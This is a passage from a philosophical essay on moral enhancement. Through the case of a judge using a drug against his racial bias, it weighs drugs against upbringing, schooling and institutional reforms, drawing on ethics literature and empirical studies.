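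But James has already used his reason, and it has not cured him. Aristotle would have expected this, since he thought adults go on needing habituation. Eberl and Ajibola, in *Can We Biotechnologically Construct a Morally Better Human?* (2025), compare Aristotelian moral education with drugs, brain stimulation and genetic changes. They worry about what these interventions would do to agency, and would rather improve the traditional methods. Yet they accept that some biomedical methods could help people overcome weakness of will, which is more or less James's problem, by bringing their desires into line with the desires they want to have.

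Preparing a child to reason also cannot be the only justification for training her. A girl with a severe learning disability may never be able to discuss moral principles, but her parents are still right to teach her not to hit. Parents stop a toddler from biting partly because it hurts other children. James could give a similar justification, because unfair sentences hurt the people who receive them.

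### Reichlin's four charges

Reichlin's moral agency argument is the most systematic case against treating drugs and education alike. He begins by contrasting moral enhancement with cognitive enhancement. A memory-enhancing drug might let a lover of poetry recite whole cantos of Dante and a football fan recite his team's line-ups for the past 25 years, but it would not make the football fan prefer Dante. Reichlin argues that biomedical moral enhancement, by contrast, changes what people think and care about, and he expects it to damage moral agency in four ways.

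He first argues that people lose freedom when a drug changes their behaviour without their conscious deliberation. Like Harris's worry about freedom, this objection either implies that early discipline is also wrong or applies only to people who can already deliberate.

Reichlin also objects that a drug may make people behave better while leaving them less moral. People discover many of their moral reasons by reflecting on their emotional reactions, so someone who feels less may also notice less. He also writes that there is nothing authentically moral in doing something for reasons that one does not know. This is true of a toddler who shares because her father claps, but nobody thinks he should wait to clap until she can explain why sharing is good. The worry about noticing less is more serious, and it applies to any method that dulls a useful feeling, including an upbringing that teaches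 boys to be ashamed of pity. It doesn't apply to James unless his aversion helps him notice something true about the defendants.

The third charge concerns identity. Reichlin considers people who do little for the global poor and are conditioned to be more helpful. Some may have had moral reasons for not helping, perhaps libertarian ones, and might well regret the conditioning and wish they had been convinced instead. This is a persuasive objection to conditioning adults. A toddler has no considered opinions for her parents to override, but that is true whether they train her or give her a drug. Parents also affect what sort of person she becomes far more than conditioning would affect a settled libertarian.

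Reichlin's last objection is that biomedical enhancement imposes a moral outlook that someone else has chosen, whereas education lets each person make "a personal synthesis" of what her culture offers. This fairly describes a teenager who argues with her parents, but a two-year-old adopts her parents' outlook almost whole and later uses parts of it to judge the rest. Parents may choose the wrong values, as may a state that wants to enhance its citizens, but that danger comes from the people choosing as well as from their methods.

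Reichlin accepts that his four charges are much weaker against someone who freely chooses to enhance himself, so they are strongest against treatment without consent. Children do not consent to their upbringing. His best defence of upbringing is again that it leads to independent judgement, though he admits that education can degenerate into indoctrination.

His comparison is uneven because he sets an ideal education against a drug that simply removes inclinations. A defender of drugs could idealise too, and describe one that James chooses, understands and can stop taking, and that helps him to think. If neither side may idealise, the critic has to defend the education that children really receive. Kant complained that parents mostly prepared their children for worldly success, that rulers wanted useful subjects, and that private education largely neglected moral training. Many children still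 hear "because I said so" more often than they hear a reason. James acquired his aversion from a real upbringing in which nobody gave him arguments for it.

Real drugs would disappoint people too, since some patients would take the wrong dose or get a prescription after a ten-minute appointment with a doctor who misunderstood the problem. Traditional education has a much longer record, though philosophers disagree about how good it is. DeGrazia calls traditional methods "at best, modestly effective". Reichlin replies by pointing to the progress that women and ethnic and religious minorities have made towards equal rights since ancient times. But that progress also owed much to laws and political struggle, and for centuries parents had passed the old prejudices on to their children. The record gives us good reason to go on educating people, but it does not show that education succeeds only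 when it works through reasons.

In *Amoral enhancement*, Saskia Verkiel (2017) makes the related objection that Douglas's defence does not address Harris's worry about freedom of choice. She argues that they conceive of this freedom differently, since Douglas is concerned with its quantity and Harris with its quality. She concludes that the enhancement Douglas defends is amoral, rather than moral or immoral.

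When a frown stops a baby from biting, the change is amoral because the baby has not made a moral choice. Her mother has no reason to mind, since she is helping the baby become someone who can make one. "Amoral" is a more serious criticism if it applies to James, who can already make moral choices. But he wants to improve the quality of those choices. If he can weigh the evidence against a black defendant as carefully as he weighs it against a white one, he is choosing better by Harris's own standard, which is to decide on the basis of evidence and argument.

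### Doing the right thing and deserving credit

Perhaps these critics mean that drugs could improve what people do without making them deserve credit for it. Douglas examines this possibility in *Enhancing Moral Conformity and Enhancing Moral Worth* (2014), which Danaher discusses in a series for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Douglas distinguishes moral conformity, the extent to which a person does what morality requires, from moral worth, the extent to which her conduct deserves moral praise. Kant gave the example of a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because a reputation for honesty is good for business. The shopkeeper conforms to morality, but his honesty has no moral worth.

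Douglas rejects an argument that conduct has worth only if the person acts from duty. Even if the argument is correct, James can act from duty. Before he took the drug, he wanted to be fair because fairness was his duty, and afterwards he can act on the same motive with less interference. A drug that instead made him fond of black defendants would be more open to the objection, since he might then treat them well out of fondness.

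Another argument in the IEET series concerns how people acquire their motives. If good conduct deserves less praise when the person did not acquire the motive through deliberation, then almost everybody deserves less praise than we thought, because most people began to care about others long before they could deliberate about it. The critic could say that an adult makes her early kindness her own by thinking about it and approving of it. That seems right, but people could also think about and approve of motives that a drug had helped to produce.

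Critics also object that drugs are unreliable, because weakening an emotion improves conduct only in the right circumstances. Douglas agrees, but says that trying to improve through deliberation is "unreliable in precisely the same way". People who think hard about what to do still reach wrong conclusions, or reach the right one and do not act on it.

Reichlin replies that deliberation and drugs fail in different ways. Deliberation usually fails because of temptation, distraction or weakness of will, and the person still has the abilities she needed. A drug may fail because it has removed something she needs. A bystander who has got rid of his impulsive aggression with a drug will not have it when he sees the street attack in Douglas's example, however carefully he thinks.

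This is a good objection, and unlike Reichlin's four charges, it applies to people who choose to take the drug. It is much stronger against a lasting treatment for aggression than against James's drug, because it is hard to describe a trial in which James would need his racial aversion.

It also applies to some ordinary upbringing. A woman whose parents punished her for contradicting adults may be unable at forty to tell a surgeon that he has marked the wrong knee. Kant thought that habits formed by discipline weaken over the years, which would make this less of a danger. But the psychologist Wendy Wood, on whom Vigani relies, calls habits "sticky" because they resist change, which is useful only when the habit is good. Deliberation can also destroy a useful response. A man who argues himself into an ideology that treats pity as weakness may, after twenty years, no longer feel pity.

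Parents and doctors should therefore consider what a person will be able to do in situations they did not foresee. Parents who explain their rules and let a child practise making decisions do well by this standard. A drug that permanently removed all aggression would do badly, as would a childhood spent learning never to answer back.

### Alison, Beth and a fortunate childhood

Gordon and colleagues consider whether enhancement would make moral improvement less of an achievement, an idea that comes from debates about sport and study drugs. Someone who reaches a summit by helicopter gets the same view as a climber but has not achieved the same thing. If an achievement's value depends on the person's own effort and ability, it is worth less when an enhancer replaces much of that effort and ability. The philosopher Michael Sandel holds that in such cases any credit belongs "to the pharmacist".

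Gordon and colleagues imagine two women, Alison and Beth, who are both quick to lose their tempers, hold petty grudges, and cheat on their taxes and their partners. Alison spends years reading, reflecting and practising until she becomes patient, honest and loyal. Beth can't be bothered to do this and takes a pill that instantly gives her the same character, just as deep and lasting. Gordon and colleagues think the pill probably makes Beth's improvement less valuable, but that this is only one consideration and others may outweigh it. They suggest that nobody should have to suffer mistreatment while Alison works on herself.

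Douglas had used a similar pair in 2008. Smith can improve his motives with a pill, while Jones can make the same improvement by other means. Douglas hoped that anyone who thought Jones had a reason to improve would see that Smith had one too. The case of Alison and Beth shows that two people can have the same reason to improve and still deserve different amounts of credit for doing so.

Gordon and colleagues think Beth's pill is a misleading example because it causes the whole improvement on its own. They call this determinative enhancement and think it unrealistic. They have more hope for facilitative enhancement, in which a drug or device helps someone learn but she still has to do the learning herself. Sparrow had contrasted a reader of Tolstoy, who learns reasons to be less judgemental, with someone who takes a pill and merely has different sentiments. Gordon and colleagues reply with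 the case of someone who reads Tolstoy while taking a pill. The pill might make the novel's moral lessons clearer or more compelling, but she would still have to read the novel, and she could still disagree with Tolstoy.

Gordon and colleagues cite a trial in which smokers took psilocybin, the active substance in magic mushrooms, as part of a programme to help them quit. In interviews, some described new insights into themselves and their reasons for smoking. One woman said she had realised that she was not "a 'smoker'". Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that these are selected quotations from a single study, and smoking is not mainly a moral failing. Other people have kept authoritarian views after taking psychedelics, or have become radicalised. Gordon and colleagues take this as evidence that such drugs do not determine the result. It is also a reason for caution, because a drug that makes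 Tolstoy more compelling might also make extremist writing more compelling.

They make a similar argument about a virtual-reality film that showed the lives of refugee children. Compared with a control film, it did not directly increase viewers' empathy or compassion, but its viewers began to reason about moral questions in less self-interested ways. Their remaining example is a proposed AI system that would question a user's moral reasoning but leave the decision to the user.

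The distinction is less clear for someone with a quick temper. A drug that directly makes him slower to anger determines his temper, but it also helps him think before he acts. Gordon and colleagues would give him no credit for the calmer temper, except perhaps for deciding to change the old one. He can still earn credit for what he does once he is calm. The same seems true of James, and of anyone whose parents taught them to control their temper before they were old enough to see why it mattered.

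Suppose Alison and Beth have a friend, Clare, whose parents were patient and fair. At twenty-five, Clare is as honest and even-tempered as Alison has become after years of work, but she has never had to struggle with herself as an adult. If the value of good character depends on one's own effort, Clare's is worth less than Alison's. But as with Walker's twins, that would have been no reason for her parents to help her less. If a fortunate childhood lowers the value of an achievement in the same way a pill does, that loss of value is not a strong reason to avoid either.

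One might reply that Clare did make an effort when she was small. A three-year-old needs many attempts to learn to wait for a turn on the swings, and her parents could only help. That effort distinguishes Clare from Beth, whose pill required none, but it distinguishes her less from someone who uses a drug to help her learn. How much effort a child has to make also depends partly on her temperament, for which she deserves no credit either.

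People may also disapprove of Beth partly because she was lazy. Clare could not choose how she became good, but Beth could have done the work and did not want to. If Beth had spent ten years trying to control her temper and had taken the pill only when everything else failed, she would be more like James and would seem much more admirable.

Vigani explains that Aristotle distinguished the virtuous person from the merely continent one, who does what she should but has to overcome contrary desires. He thought the virtuous person was better, though she struggles less, so he would not have measured goodness by effort. Clare's friends probably agree. They value her honesty and care little about how hard it was for her to become honest.

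Gordon and colleagues offer a further reason not to rely on effort. They draw on an account of sport by Hannah Maslen, Savulescu and Carin Hunt, who argue that people deserve praise for a commitment to a worthwhile goal that requires sacrifice. In an example of Sartre's, a young man has to choose between fighting for his country in the Second World War and staying with his mother. Even if he decides in an instant, he gives up something important either way. On this account, Clare deserves praise if she cancels her holiday to look after a sick friend, even if she never considered doing anything else. James deserves it if he sentences fairly and loses the good opinion of colleagues who admire severity, because he still suffers that loss when he takes the drug.

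## If we might instil the wrong values, should we stop teaching morality?

James's drug could go wrong in two ways. It might dull other feelings along with his racial aversion, such as his unease when a police witness changes his story. Or it might do exactly what he wanted, but what he wanted might be wrong. For example, a judge who thought mercy was a weakness could take a drug that succeeded in getting rid of his pity.

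Harris's third concern, moral decline, covers both clumsy methods and bad values, which need different remedies. A more precise drug would help with the first problem but could make the second worse, because people with bad values could act on them more efficiently. Parents and teachers face both problems too. They may use a clumsy method, such as hitting a child for hitting, or use a good method to teach something false.

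### The baby and the bathwater

Harris calls bluntness a "baby and bathwater" problem. He takes the point from Peter Strawson, who argued in his essay on free will, *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), that strong reactions such as resentment are an essential part of how we relate to one another. This is why Harris worries about losing our aversion to torturers. He sees a similar danger in an idea he finds in Persson and Savulescu, who cite research suggesting that people register race automatically, using mental mechanisms that evolved to keep track of alliances. A drug that disrupted these mechanisms might also weaken people's ties to their own families.

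Douglas concedes most of this. A lot of envy makes people worse, but a little can spur them to do something worthwhile. He concludes that moral enhancement requires fine-tuning emotions to the person and the circumstances, and that the available tools are rather blunt. But he doubts that xenophobia is, in normal circumstances, "*at all* conducive to morality". If he is right, James doesn't have to worry about weakening his aversion too much, only about what else the drug might weaken.

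Nicholas Agar, whom Earp, Douglas and Savulescu discuss, thinks it is safer to correct a defect than to make someone better than normal, because defects such as a psychopath's lack of empathy are often isolated and easy to identify, whereas exceptional goodness requires several dispositions to grow in balance. Earp, Douglas and Savulescu reply that a single change could be enough for a person who is already exceptionally good in every respect but one. They also argue that it would be best to improve a person's control over her empathy, so that she feels it when it helps and can set it aside when it misleads her. That would address Harris's worry, but it would be hard to achieve with a drug.

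A father who wants his son to be less aggressive has the same problem, since he still wants the boy to defend his sister from bullies. But he can tell his son off for shoving her and praise him for defending her, whereas a tablet to reduce aggression would affect both impulses.

### What the drugs have done so far

The closest thing to James's drug is propranolol, which doctors prescribe for high blood pressure and some performers take for stage fright. Terbeck, Kahane, McTavish and colleagues (2012), in *Propranolol Reduces Implicit Negative Racial Bias*, gave 36 white volunteers either a single dose or a placebo. An hour or two later, the placebo group showed the usual implicit bias and the propranolol group showed none. The drug did not change the racial attitudes people reported when asked directly. The result is striking, but the sample was very small and there seems to have been no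 large attempt to repeat the study. Like other changes in implicit bias, it is also weak evidence of how James would sentence.

Citalopram, an antidepressant that acts on serotonin, seems to make people more reluctant to cause harm. In *Serotonin Selectively Influences Moral Judgment and Behavior Through Effects on Harm Aversion* (2010), Crockett, Clark, Hauser and colleagues gave it to a small group of healthy volunteers. On the drug, the volunteers were more likely to say that killing one person to save several was forbidden, at least when the killing was emotionally vivid. They were also less likely to reject an unfair split of money when rejecting it would have left both players with nothing.

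It is hard to say whether the volunteers had become morally better. Many utilitarians would say they had become worse at judging the dilemmas. Someone who accepts an unfair split spares the other player a loss, but also leaves his unfairness unpunished.

*Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm in Moral Decision Making* (Crockett and colleagues, 2015) reports a larger experiment with 175 people, about half of whom took part in the citalopram comparison. People on a placebo would pay about 44 pence per electric shock to spare a stranger, and those on citalopram about 73 pence. But citalopram also made people pay more to spare themselves, so it seems to increase aversion to harm in general. That might be welcome in a bully, but less so in a surgeon, who has to cause some harm to treat patients.

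Oxytocin has the most discouraging history. *Oxytocin Increases Trust in Humans* (Kosfeld, Heinrichs, Zak and colleagues, 2005) found that 45 per cent of men who had inhaled it entrusted all their money to a stranger, compared with 21 per cent of those on a placebo. Each group had only 29 men. *A Registered Replication Study on Oxytocin and Trust* (Declerck, Boone, Pauwels and colleagues, 2020) repeated the test with 677 people and found no overall effect.

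Publication bias probably made intranasal oxytocin look better than it was. In *Is There a Publication Bias in Behavioural Intranasal Oxytocin Research on Humans?*, Lane, Luminet, Nave and colleagues (2016) reviewed their own laboratory's work. They had run eight studies on 453 people and often did not find what they expected, but only one of their five publications reported a null result.

Even if oxytocin works, it may lead people to favour the wrong group. In *Oxytocin Promotes Human Ethnocentrism* (2011), De Dreu, Greer, Van Kleef and colleagues reported five experiments with Dutch men. Oxytocin made them favour their own group and, to a lesser extent, think worse of outsiders. In one experiment, the men decided whether to sacrifice one man to save five others, and those on oxytocin were more willing to sacrifice him if he had a German or Arab name than if he had a Dutch one. These results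 may not hold up, given the replication failures elsewhere in this field, but if they do, oxytocin would be a terrible choice for James.

These experiments support Harris's claim that current drugs are blunt. But they measured effects over hours, mostly in games and imagined cases, so they can't show whether people who took such drugs for years would typically become worse.

### Himmler, lobotomy and the charging bull

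Douglas illustrates the other worry with Heinrich Himmler, who believed that morality required exterminating the Jews and therefore suppressing sympathy for them. If Himmler had had a drug that suppressed this sympathy, he might have called it a moral enhancement. He encouraged the same suppression without a drug when, in a speech at Posen in 1943, he praised SS officers for having seen heaps of corpses and remained "decent".

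Some doctors and scientists did have biomedical tools, and Douglas calls the history of their use worrying. His examples include frontal lobotomy, in which surgeons cut connections in the front of the brain. Its inventor, Egas Moniz, shared a Nobel Prize in 1949, and surgeons operated on tens of thousands of people. Many patients became calmer, but many also lost initiative and much of their emotional life. Since the usual aim was to treat mental illness or make patients easier to manage, lobotomy is better evidence for the danger of crude tools and reckless use than for the danger of mistaken moral ideals.

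José Delgado, a physiologist at Yale, was more openly interested in moral improvement and hoped to create a "less cruel, happier, and better man". In *Physical Control of the Mind* (1969), he described using electrodes to change behaviour in animals and people. He stopped a charging bull a few feet from him and sent a woman calmly playing the guitar into a sudden rage. The psychologist Elliot Valenstein later argued that the current had probably just forced the bull to turn, which would make the demonstration much less impressive. According to Douglas, other scientists soon defended brain stimulation as a way to quell civil rights riots, and some later used it to try to "cure" homosexuality.

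This history should make anyone wary of a scientist who offers to improve people's characters. But the scientists shared the belief that homosexuality was a defect with most people around them, and had not learned it from neuroscience. Families, schools and churches had been teaching it for generations, often by making children ashamed of what they felt. The electrodes gave a few doctors another way to act on a mistake that ordinary moral education had spread to millions of people.

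Douglas weighs the bad cases against two ordinary ones, disciplining small children and avoiding temptation, and says it is far from clear that these typically make people worse. He offers no data, but researchers have studied discipline and moral teaching in some detail.

### How well do ordinary methods work?

Physical punishment has a poor record. In Gershoff and Grogan-Kaylor's meta-analysis, spanking was associated with worse results on 13 of 17 outcomes. Gershoff's earlier review of 88 studies, *Corporal Punishment by Parents and Associated Child Behaviors and Experiences* (2002), found that children whose parents hit them were more likely to obey at once but less likely to have made moral rules their own. A parent who judges the method by its immediate result will therefore think it works. Researchers dispute the size of the harm, because difficult children provoke more punishment.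 Ferguson (2013) combined 45 longitudinal studies in *Spanking, Corporal Punishment and Negative Long-Term Outcomes* and judged the effects minimal, but neither side has found that hitting children gives them a better conscience.

School programmes in social and emotional learning do better. They teach pupils to recognise and manage their feelings, get on with others and make responsible decisions, which partly overlaps with moral education. In *The Impact of Enhancing Students' Social and Emotional Learning*, Durlak, Weissberg, Dymnicki and colleagues (2011) combined studies of 213 programmes with 270,034 pupils. They found that helpful behaviour improved by 0.24 of a standard deviation and conduct problems fell by 0.22. In *Promoting Positive Youth Development Through School-Based Social and Emotional Learning Interventions*, Taylor, Oberle, Durlak and colleagues (2017) looked at later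 results from 82 programmes. They found that the gains in behaviour lasted six months or more after the programmes ended, but were smaller, at about 0.13 or 0.14.

Large independent trials can be more disappointing. *Efficacy of Schoolwide Programs to Promote Social and Character Development and Reduce Problem Behavior in Elementary School Children* (Social and Character Development Research Consortium, 2010) reports a trial of seven programmes in 84 American primary schools. On average, the programmes did not improve pupils' behaviour or social development.

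Kindly guidance can even do harm. In the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, which began in Massachusetts in the 1930s, counsellors befriended boys for about five years, visiting their families and arranging tutoring and summer camps. *A Thirty-Year Follow-Up of Treatment Effects* (McCord, 1978) compared these boys, now grown men, with similar boys who had received no help. The men who had received help were more likely to have committed a second crime, although two-thirds of them said the programme had been good for them.

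Adults should keep trying to guide children, but they should stop using methods that fail and keep testing the others. Douglas wants people to treat blunt drugs in roughly the same way. But researchers could discover which ordinary methods fail only because many people had already used them, sometimes for decades. That is a good reason to try new drugs on a few consenting adults, such as James, long before anyone gives them to children.

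### Keeping to what people agree on

Better methods do not help a parent who has the wrong values. DeGrazia points out that parents should not instil false values, so parents too have to ask how they can be sure that theirs are right, as do teachers who encourage civility or concern for the poor. He answers that public schools, when they teach values properly, keep to those that people who care about morality do not seriously dispute. States could apply the same limit to biomedical enhancement and support only changes that are improvements on every reasonable moral view. Reasonable views include those of socialists and libertarians but not those of neo-Nazis. Parents, and adults choosing for themselves, could go somewhat further and follow their own reasonable views.

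DeGrazia thinks this leaves much common ground. He lists sadism, strong prejudice against outsiders, weakness of will and impulsive violence as defects that all reasonable people recognise. James's aversion clearly belongs on the list. But DeGrazia also includes a failure to grasp how wealthy people benefit from the legacies of colonialism and from current injustices, which many reasonable people would dispute.

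Schaefer (2014), in *Moral Enhancement and Moral Disagreement*, raises a deeper objection, that people can agree and still be wrong. If everyone shares a mistake, sticking to the consensus protects it. In 1950, a committee of thoughtful Americans of many political views might well have agreed that homosexuality was a defect. DeGrazia could reply that the committee was being unreasonable, but its members wouldn't have known it. His rule is still useful because it would stop a government from imposing the views of one party or church, but it can't protect anyone from the errors of a whole society, whether a teacher or a doctor applies it.

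### Schaefer's indirect route

Schaefer proposes improving how people arrive at moral views while leaving the content of those views to them. He calls an enhancement direct if it aims to bring someone's beliefs, motives or actions into line with what the enhancer thinks is right. An indirect enhancement makes people better at finding and doing what is right without specifying what that is, for example by improving their logic or reducing their biases. Douglas instead uses "direct" for changes to emotion that do not work through better thinking. A school assembly against racism could be direct in Schaefer's sense even if it changed pupils' minds with accurate information.

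Schaefer borrows much of his argument from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. We are all fallible, and we discover our moral mistakes partly because some people disagree with us. A large programme of direct enhancement would reduce disagreement, so if the programme was mistaken, fewer people would be left to notice. Mill's example of fallibility was the emperor Marcus Aurelius, a wise and humane man who persecuted Christians because he thought social unity depended on it. Schaefer thinks choosing popular traits such as altruism or justice wouldn't avoid the problem, because people disagree about what justice is and how much altruism morality demands.

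Schaefer objects to enhancement on a large scale, not to cases like James's, and he would let people alter their own inclinations to match their considered judgements. He admits that this can go wrong. Huckleberry Finn thinks he ought to turn in Jim, a runaway slave, and does the right thing only because his will is weak. Earp, Douglas and Savulescu add that the weaker Himmler's will was, the better. Schaefer replies that such cases are unusual, since considered judgements usually take more into account than passing inclinations do.

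Schaefer accepts that his argument also counts against much ordinary moral teaching. In his thesis, he rules out telling pupils the correct moral view, and even Aristotle's method of having them imitate virtuous people, because nobody can reliably say who the virtuous people are. He wants children to learn logic and the common biases much earlier. He also objects to civics lessons that present a country's system of government as just, and to advertisements that portray school dropouts as losers. In the thesis he calls for neutrality in private education as well as public, but in his 2015 article he allows that parents may perhaps teach their own children more dogmatically.

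This position is consistent, and it is attractive for sixteen-year-olds but much less so for five-year-olds. A teacher who finds three children tormenting a fourth should not ask the class to consider both sides. Earp, Douglas and Savulescu similarly say that Schaefer would need to show how direct enhancement is worse than the existing moral education of children, which sometimes instils values before it explains them.

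Schaefer could say that the teacher is only enforcing a rule, since he accepts punishment that leaves people's ideas and motives alone. But the teacher also hopes the three will come to feel sorry for what they did, and it would be strange to ask her not to hope for that.

Neutrality has another drawback, which Schaefer acknowledges. People who run an indirect programme can't check whether it has made anyone morally better, because that would mean judging the results by their own moral views. They can only check whether people reason better, so a school that stayed neutral in this way could not count a fall in bullying as a success.

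His argument is strongest where one authority shapes many people in the same way. Different parents make different mistakes, and their children meet at school and discover that other families live differently. A government that gave everyone the same drug would have no such way to correct its mistakes, but a single national curriculum in morality would have much the same problem.

### Sparrow, Huang and the state's ideal of a good person

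Sparrow makes a related complaint about the state in *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement* (2014). He argues that a government that enhanced its citizens would be committed to moral perfectionism, meaning it would use its power to promote one ideal of how to live. Even if everyone agreed that altruism and justice are good, someone would have to decide how much of each to aim for. That decision would fall to experts, who might give people characters they would never have wanted.

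Huang, in *Who's afraid of Perfectionist Moral Enhancement?*, shares Sparrow's unease but thinks his argument would also rule out compulsory moral education, which Sparrow explicitly endorses, because it too promotes an ideal of how to live. Huang agrees that education should teach pupils to think for themselves, but points out that this also promotes a value, one that not everyone ranks so highly. A critic can therefore question a liberal teacher's right to decide which values to promote, just as Sparrow questions the experts' right to do so.

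This seems a good reply to the argument as Sparrow states it. If the fault lies in promoting any ideal, the liberal classroom has the same fault. Sparrow could say that some ideals, or some ways of imposing them, are worse than others, but then he needs a principle for deciding which ones are worse.

Huang offers one, taken from the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum. They ask what people need to pursue almost any kind of good life, such as health, bodily integrity and the ability to reason about what to do. A state may promote such "thin" values but should not impose "thick" ones, which leave less room for other ways of living. For example, nearly every tradition values close relationships, but the Confucian ideal of filial piety is much thicker because it tells people to obey their parents even against their own moral judgement.

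By this standard, Huang finds the proposals of Persson and Savulescu too thick. The altruism that oxytocin might produce is thicker than it sounds, because it favours one's own group, which conflicts with the view that everyone's interests count equally. Even a drug without this bias would raise the question of whether altruism should take priority over other values. Someone who supports slow progress on climate change because she cares about proper legislative procedure, for example, does not need to be made more altruistic. Huang thinks state enhancement could be acceptable if it helped people develop whatever values they chose.

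Her test differs slightly from DeGrazia's because it is based on what people need whatever view they hold, rather than on what reasonable views have in common. A society's shared prejudices are therefore less likely to pass her test. Someone still has to decide what counts as a need, and Huang notes that Nussbaum defends a universal list while Sen refuses to draw one up.

### Changing one's mind later

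Moral lessons usually start out thick, tied to the details and beliefs of a particular culture. A teacher who tells the story of the Good Samaritan, for example, has to explain who the Samaritans were and may pass on some Christian ideas. Huang thinks this is acceptable as long as pupils can later revise what they have learned. In this she follows Habermas, who thought that people can revise what they took from their upbringing but might not be able to do the same with genes their parents had designed. Huang also suggests that the teacher add stories about altruism from other cultures.

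This is probably the best reason for treating a lesson and a genetic change differently. But upbringing can be very hard to revise, as one of Huang's own examples shows. She cites figures from Sen on people affected by the Bengal famine of 1943. Only 2.5 per cent of widows described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with 48.5 per cent of widowers, although the widows were badly affected too. Huang's explanation is that the women had absorbed norms that made it difficult for them even to recognise their own suffering.

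The effects of Nazi schooling also lasted. *Nazi Indoctrination and Anti-Semitic Beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) used surveys from 1996 and 2006. Among Germans who had grown up under the regime, committed anti-Semites were two to three times as common as in the population as a whole, even after half a century in a society that officially condemned such views. The effect was greatest in districts that had supported anti-Semitic parties before 1914, so the schools seem to have built on what families believed.

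Some drugs are much easier to undo. Propranolol wears off within a day or so, and if James disliked its effects he could stop taking it. A lobotomy is permanent, and so is an edited gene, at least for now. So irreversibility is a reason for caution, but it doesn't separate biomedical methods from ordinary ones, because a childhood in a closed sect is harder to undo than a daily tablet and easier to undo than brain surgery.

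A person also has to want to undo the change. Suppose a drug made James indifferent to defendants in general. He might not notice that anything was wrong, or care if a colleague told him, so he might see no reason to stop taking it even if he could. People who grow up in a sect may be in the same position, though they are more likely to meet someone who left.

Speed matters for a similar reason. If a mother is making her daughter too timid, a grandmother, a teacher or the girl herself has years to object. A drug that changed the girl's temperament in a week would give them less time. But a sudden change is also easier to see. Many parents never notice what they are teaching because it happens so slowly, and nobody in James's childhood seems to have noticed in time.

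These differences support stricter rules for some interventions than for others, whether or not they are biomedical. A permanent change imposed by a state on every child would be very hard to justify, because an error would affect everyone and might leave nobody able to recognise it. James's use of the drug is far easier to justify, because he chooses it himself, takes it only on the days he sits in court, and can ask the court's statistician to compare his sentences for black and white defendants convicted of similar offences. The comparison might take several years, since one judge sees few closely matched cases, so in the meantime he should tell a colleague what he is taking.

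## Would the objections rule out institutions designed to improve conduct?

James's court could try to make him fairer without giving him a drug. It could review his sentences, limit his discretion or keep certain facts from him. This would be institutional moral enhancement, which means trying to improve people's motives or conduct by changing the rules, roles or surroundings in which they act.

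### Bureaucracy in reverse

Douglas opens his reply to Harris with institutions. He observes that ordinary people made many of the worst atrocities of the 20th century possible, and mentions Christopher Browning's book about the Holocaust, *Ordinary Men*. Nazi Germany divided responsibility for genocide among many levels of bureaucracy, which made it easy for people to allow or contribute to the killing. Douglas suggests that other structures might make it easier "to think and do the right thing". He calls these "external, institutional means" of enhancing morality and presents biomedical enhancement as a parallel possibility.

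Bureaucracy explains the conduct of the official who timetabled the trains better than that of the men in Browning's book, reserve policemen who shot Jews at close range. Before their first massacre, at Józefów in Poland in 1942, their commander offered to excuse the older men who did not feel up to it, and only about a dozen of some 500 accepted at once. Browning thought conformity was a large part of the reason, because anyone who stepped out did so in front of his comrades and left the killing to them. A better institution might therefore have to let people refuse in private, as well as make clear who is responsible for what.

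Sparrow strongly opposes Persson and Savulescu's programme but is optimistic about institutions. In *Better living through chemistry*, he argues that war, terrorism and climate change arise mostly from economic and political inequality, and that some societies have kept such dangers under control for long periods without altering anyone's brain. He claims that removing incentives for selfishness and short-term thinking would do more good than any biomedical programme. He gives no figures, but the claim is plausible given how little the drugs have achieved so far. He also asks why people who are too selfish to deal with climate change would use moral enhancement well. The same question applies to institutional reform, since the people who could remove a bad incentive often profit from it. But institutional reform has succeeded many times, while improving a population's morals with a drug has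 no precedent.

Sparrow might not call such reforms moral enhancement. He points out that a sedative gas can stop an assault without making the attacker a better person. Similarly, a banker who stops selling bad loans because his bonus no longer depends on sales may be no more honest than before. But his conduct has improved, and that counts as moral enhancement on Douglas's wider definition. The reform has also removed a motive that competed with his honesty, much as James hopes his drug will do.

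### Five changes to James's court

Suppose a chief judge wants fairer sentences. She could give judges reasons to change by sending them the court's figures on race and sentencing. She could change their incentives by publishing each judge's record. She could remove options by fixing the sentence for each offence. She could hide biasing information by having clerks delete names, photographs and any mention of race from the files in cases that judges decide on paper. Many universities similarly hide students' names from examiners. Or she could change how judges feel through their working conditions, with quieter rooms and shorter sittings.

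Harris thinks education and better reasoning are the obvious remedy for prejudice, and only the figures clearly count as either. The other measures might not weaken James's aversion, but some of them could still work. With fixed sentences, James would have to give black and white defendants the same sentence for the same offence, whatever he felt. Bias could still affect other stages, for instance if prosecutors charged black defendants with more serious offences. But a court that mainly wants fair sentences has less need to change its judges' feelings than James has to change his own.

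Harris's worry about the freedom to fall applies most obviously to fixed sentences, because they remove a wrong option. It also applies to anonymous files. James can hardly discriminate against a defendant because of his race if he doesn't know what it is, and an examiner can't favour a friend whose paper he can't identify. Figures, published records and a quiet room all leave judges free to be unfair.

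Anonymous marking may be a better counterexample to Harris than the philanderer. Universities impose it on examiners, and it makes one kind of wrongdoing nearly impossible. It doesn't correct examiners' false beliefs, and it even stops them from knowing whose paper they are marking. Yet hardly anyone thinks they have lost a precious freedom. Harris could reply that it helps them reason better by removing a distraction, but James could say the same about his drug. A better reply is that anonymous marking doesn't change the examiner's character and affects only a small part of his life. That would be a reason to object to drugs that change people deeply, though James's drug is meant to change only one feeling.

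Critics who want moral change to come through reasons should be happy with the figures but uneasy about the anonymous files and the quiet rooms. Published records are harder to classify. They give James a reason to be fair, but it may be only that he doesn't want to look bad in the newspaper, a self-interested reason like that of Kant's honest shopkeeper.

The fear of moral decline applies to all five measures. Misleading figures could make judges more biased, and fixed sentences rule out mercy as well as spite. Anonymous files would prevent James from noticing that the police had stopped a man only because he was black. Institutions can be as indiscriminate as drugs, and they can also serve terrible values, as the Nazi bureaucracy did.

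### The pink cells

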